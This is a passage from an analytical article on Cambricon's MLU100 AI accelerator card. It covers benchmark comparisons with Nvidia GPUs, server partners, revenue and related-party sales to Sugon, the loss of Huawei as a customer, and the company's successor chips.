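In the Paleozoic study, Liu and colleagues compared the MLU100 with Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card. They ran the Nvidia card with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up inference. With Cambricon's existing tools, the MLU100 was much slower.

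The researchers pointed out that the GPU won although its theoretical floating-point speed was only half as high. But that comparison used the MLU100's sparse peak of 64 TFLOPS in FP16. The GPU's 32 TFLOPS was twice what the MLU100 could reach on a network without zeros, and its memory bandwidth was about six times as high, at 616 GB/s against 102.4 GB/s, which makes its advantage much less surprising.

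Liu and colleagues then fused all the layers of each network into a single block and ran it on all 32 cores. This made the MLU100 significantly faster, especially on ResNet and AlexNet, whose layers are small. TensorRT allowed at most one convolution in a fused block, so the GPU could not reduce memory traffic between convolutions in the same way.

The GPU was still faster on VGG-19 and MobileNet. VGG-19 has large layers, and the repeated work at the edges took more time than fusion saved. MobileNet uses a kind of convolution that handles each channel separately and reuses little data. Making it fast would have required lower-level changes than CNML allowed.

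Liu and colleagues did not measure power, so their test did not establish which card was more efficient. They list a thermal design power of 250 watts for the GPU and 110 watts for the MLU100. If both cards drew that much, the MLU100 would have matched the GPU's efficiency at 44% of its speed.

The settings in this comparison were also far from the best for the MLU100. In the DLFusion tests, fusing everything and using all 32 cores was slower than choosing the blocks and core counts separately. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the GPU comparison with DLFusion, so it is unknown how much of the gap better tuning would have closed.

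## Server partners, buyers and sales

Three companies joined Cambricon on stage in May 2018: the server makers Lenovo and Sugon, and iFlytek, which makes speech-recognition software.

Lenovo offered the card as an add-on for its ThinkSystem SR650, a server with two Intel Xeon CPUs. According to Cutress, each server could take up to two cards. Two cards would have given the server an INT8 peak of 64 TOPS on networks without zeros, or 256 TOPS by the advertised figure. Synced wrote that the SR650 was "based on" the MLU100, which overstates the card's role, since the server ran on Intel chips.

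Sugon announced PHANERON, a new series of servers for the card. Neither Synced nor CGTN gave the number of cards per server or any measured speed.

Only iFlytek presented test results. CGTN reported that the chip saved "five more times in power consumption" than a rival's GPU cloud service, presumably meaning that it used about a fifth of the energy for the same work. CGTN did not identify the GPU, the network or the number format, or say whether iFlytek counted the power of the whole server or only of the card. A second figure, a 9.8% gain in speech-recognition accuracy, was for processing on a phone, so it probably concerned Cambricon's phone designs.

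The peak figures give a rough idea of when the energy claim could be true. Without its tensor cores, Nvidia's V100 card reaches about 0.24 TOPS per watt in INT8. The MLU100 reaches 1.6 if it can skip three-quarters of the multiplications, and 0.4 if it can skip none. Its advantage over the V100 ranges from less than twofold to almost sevenfold. A fivefold advantage would require a heavily pruned network, though it would have been easier to reach against an older GPU.

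### Reception and valuation

State media presented the MLU100 as a national first, while the specialist press was more interested in whether it could compete with Nvidia. Cutress reported that David Schor of WikiChip thought it could become Nvidia's first major competitor among chips designed only for machine learning, provided Cambricon made it available to commercial partners. Cutress pointed out that Nvidia already had a large user base, several generations of experience and software for its hardware. Cambricon offered development kits on its website but had not explained in detail how it would support the new chip.

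Cutress also thought Huawei, which was Cambricon's main customer, would probably put the chips in its own servers. But five months later, Huawei presented its own Ascend chips.

CGTN, Synced and Cutress did not give a price for the card. One of Cutress's readers, Bizwacky, suggested that the card could be good value with 30% of the performance of Nvidia's cards if it cost about 10% as much.

In June 2018 a funding round valued Cambricon at 2.5 billion US dollars, roughly 2,000 times its 2017 revenue. Investors paid about 2.4 billion yuan into the company during 2018, according to Cambricon. Lenovo, a launch partner, also held shares through one of its funds, and the head of a Lenovo investment firm joined Cambricon's supervisory board in July 2018. When Cambricon listed in Shanghai two years later, the issue price of 64.39 yuan per share valued it at 25.8 billion yuan, or about 3.7 billion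 dollars.

### No card sales in 2018

Cambricon's accounts show no revenue from cloud chips and cards in 2018. The 363,000 yuan it earned outside licensing that year came mainly from custom development. Cambricon told investors that its cloud products were still in development in 2017 and 2018 and that volume sales began in 2019, which was at least eight months after the MLU100's launch. At the end of 2018 it held materials and had goods at contractors for processing, but had no finished products in stock.

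The table shows where the company's revenue came from in 2019.

| Business | Revenue in 2019 (million yuan) |
|---|---|
| Computing clusters | 296.2 |
| Cloud chips and cards | 78.9 |
| Licensing of processor designs | 68.8 |
| Total, including minor items | 443.9 |

For the clusters, Cambricon combined its own cards and software with servers, storage and network equipment from other companies, and charged for the project as a whole.

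### Sugon and the Hengqin platform

Sugon bought 63.8 million yuan's worth of cards in 2019, which made up 80.94% of Cambricon's revenue from cloud chips and cards that year. Almost all of them were for one project, a publicly funded AI computing platform in Hengqin, a district of the southern city of Zhuhai. ICT, the institute where Cambricon's founders had worked, had signed a cooperation agreement on the platform with the district's administration.

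The Chinese Academy of Sciences paid for the first phase, and Sugon was the system integrator. Cambricon sold Sugon 63.45 million yuan's worth of products for this phase. Sugon's other card purchases that year totaled about 400,000 yuan.

The district paid for the second phase and gave Cambricon the contract without competing bids. This brought in another 207.1 million yuan in 2019, which Cambricon counted as cluster revenue. The two phases together made up 60.94% of the company's revenue that year.

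Sugon, the buyer, and Cambricon, the seller, were also connected through Zhongke Suanyuan, a state-owned holding firm under the Academy's institute, ICT. Zhongke Suanyuan held 18.24% of Cambricon before the listing, and Cambricon lists Sugon as a company that Zhongke Suanyuan controlled. In the first phase, the Academy funded a project in which Sugon bought Cambricon's cards. Cambricon said it had agreed market prices with Sugon, and its independent directors found the dealings fair. Even if the prices were fair, Sugon might not have chosen these cards for an ordinary commercial customer.

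Sugon also paid Cambricon 6.1 million yuan in 2019 for trial cards from its development work, and Cambricon did not count the payment as revenue. Cambricon bought servers from Sugon for 4.6 million yuan.

### The other buyers

Customers with no such connection to Cambricon bought chips and cards for 15.04 million yuan in 2019, 19.06% of the total. The main ones were the technology company Jiangsu Hengruitong, the large server maker Inspur, and Kingsoft Cloud. Kingsoft Cloud owed Cambricon 2.56 million yuan at the end of the year, which suggests its orders were small. Sales that Cambricon classed as foreign came to about 830,000 yuan and went to Taiwan and a bonded zone in Shenzhen.

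Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, tried the MLU100 in a joint research project that began in January 2018. Cambricon helped Didi build a platform for running neural networks on the chip, and says the project confirmed the chip's technical approach. Cambricon doesn't report any speeds, the number of cards or any later orders from Didi.

Lenovo was not among Cambricon's five largest customers in 2018 or 2019. In a 2020 document, Cambricon named Inspur, Lenovo and H3C as partners whose servers held two, four or eight of its cards, but warned that server makers other than Sugon had bought little. The 2018 announcements were a poor guide to sales because listing a card as an option costs a server maker far less than buying it in quantity.

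### How much of this was the MLU100?

Cambricon reported one combined revenue figure for the MLU100 and its successor, the MLU270, which it also shipped in 2019. In its account of production and prices, the company gives neither the number of cards sold nor a price per card, saying only that prices varied by model and discounts by type of customer.

Almost all of Cambricon's revenue from cloud chips and cards in the first half of 2019 appears to have come in the second quarter. For the first half of 2020, the company expected 63 to 65 million yuan from these products, down 1.62% to 4.65% from a year earlier, which implies about 66.1 million yuan for the first half of 2019 (65 divided by 0.9838, or 63 divided by 0.9535). In the first quarter of 2020, this revenue rose 775.51% to 6.62 million yuan, so it was about 0.76 million in the first quarter of 2019. That leaves about 65.3 million yuan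 for the second quarter of 2019.

| Period of 2019 | Revenue from cloud chips and cards (million yuan) | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 0.8 | 1% |
| April to June | 65.3 | 83% |
| July to December | 12.8 | 16% |

Because Cambricon launched the MLU270 on 20 June 2019, ten days before the end of the first half, most of the 66.1 million yuan (just under 10 million US dollars) in first-half revenue probably came from the MLU100. Second-half revenue was only 12.8 million yuan, so at least 50.6 million of the 63.45 million yuan from Hengqin's first phase must have come in the first half.

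This is not proof, because Cambricon could have delivered MLU270 cards to Sugon before the public launch. The MLU100's total could also be higher than the estimate, since some customers may have bought it in the second half. Cambricon also used both chips in its clusters, and the 78.9 million yuan excludes the cards in those systems.

Cambricon's gross margin on cloud chips and cards was 78.23% in 2019, so customers paid about 4.6 times the direct cost. Nvidia's margin across all its products was 61.99%, though that included cheaper graphics cards for consumers. Cambricon attributed its high margin to the advanced technology in its chips. However, most of the revenue came from a sale to one connected customer, so the margin is a poor guide to what other buyers would have paid.

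The margin also leaves out design costs. In 2017 and 2018 Cambricon spent 92 million yuan on research into mid-range cloud chips, the category that best fits the MLU100 and MLU270. This was more than its 2019 revenue from cloud chips and cards.

By the end of 2019, Cambricon had written down its inventory by 2.3 million yuan, mainly because newer products had replaced an "older generation". The company does not name the older product, but it was probably the MLU100, the only earlier chip it had sold in physical form.

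### Why other customers were slow to buy

Cambricon answered doubts about its small customer base by saying that new customers take time to win. Customers had to test the cards and port their programs to Neuware before ordering in quantity, and Cambricon had to provide engineers for this work before it earned anything from them. This is a plausible explanation for slow sales in the first year. Because testing took time, a customer could also still be testing the MLU100 when the MLU270 came out 13 months later.

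Nvidia's customers had little reason to go through this process, since they already had programs that ran on its GPUs and staff who knew its software. Cambricon acknowledged that Neuware was less complete and described the V100 as absolutely dominant in the market. Researchers also ran into limits on the MLU100, such as missing operations and settings they could not change, which would have made switching harder.

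Cambricon also had a small sales staff. At the end of 2019, 26 of its 858 employees worked in marketing and sales, compared with 680 in research and development. It told investors that its sales network was incomplete, whereas Nvidia and HiSilicon had mature ones.

### Huawei's break with Cambricon

Huawei could have been an important buyer of cloud chips, but HiSilicon decided to develop its own AI processors for phones and data centres. HiSilicon's payments to Cambricon for licensed designs fell from 114.3 million yuan in 2018 to 63.7 million in 2019.

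The full effect took longer to appear. Fixed licence fees across all Cambricon's customers fell from 73.9 million yuan to 22.0 million, but royalties rose slightly, from 42.7 million to 46.8 million, because Huawei was still selling phones that used Cambricon's designs. Those phones were nearing the end of their commercial life, and for 2020 Cambricon expected only 6 to 8 million yuan from the two designs that HiSilicon had used. By the end of 2019, no customer had licensed the Cambricon-1M, the phone design launched alongside the MLU100.

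After losing Huawei as a customer, Cambricon needed cloud revenue more urgently to replace the licence fees. The cloud business also became more difficult because Huawei was now a competitor, with far more money and an established sales force.

### The successors

The MLU270 fixed some of the MLU100's weaknesses. It was faster on networks without zeros, had a new instruction set, could do some training, and had dedicated circuits for decoding images and video. A server must decode photos and video before a neural network can process them. Decoding them on the card leaves less work for the CPU, which had limited the speed of the whole system in tests of a chip that was probably the MLU100.

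In November 2017, Chen Tianshi promised to release a training chip, the MLU200, within 18 months, but Cambricon's 2020 product list does not include it. The MLU290 took over that role. TSMC made it on a 7 nm process, and it has HBM2, the type of fast memory also used in the V100, and direct links between chips for training large networks. In July 2020, more than a year after Chen's deadline, Cambricon was still testing samples and did not expect substantial revenue from the chip until 2021. Nvidia had already announced the V100's successor, the A100, on 14 May 2020.

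Cambricon launched the MLU290 in January 2021. The MLU370 followed that November, with an INT8 peak of 256 TOPS, eight times the MLU100's non-sparse figure.

In December 2022 the US Commerce Department put Cambricon on its Entity List, which bars companies from selling certain goods to listed organisations without an American licence. The restriction also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and officials would normally refuse a licence. Cambricon faced the kind of ban that had stopped ZTE in 2018.

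American limits on Nvidia's exports pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips. In the first half of 2025, Cambricon had revenue of 2.88 billion yuan, more than six times its revenue for all of 2019, and a net profit of just over 1 billion yuan.
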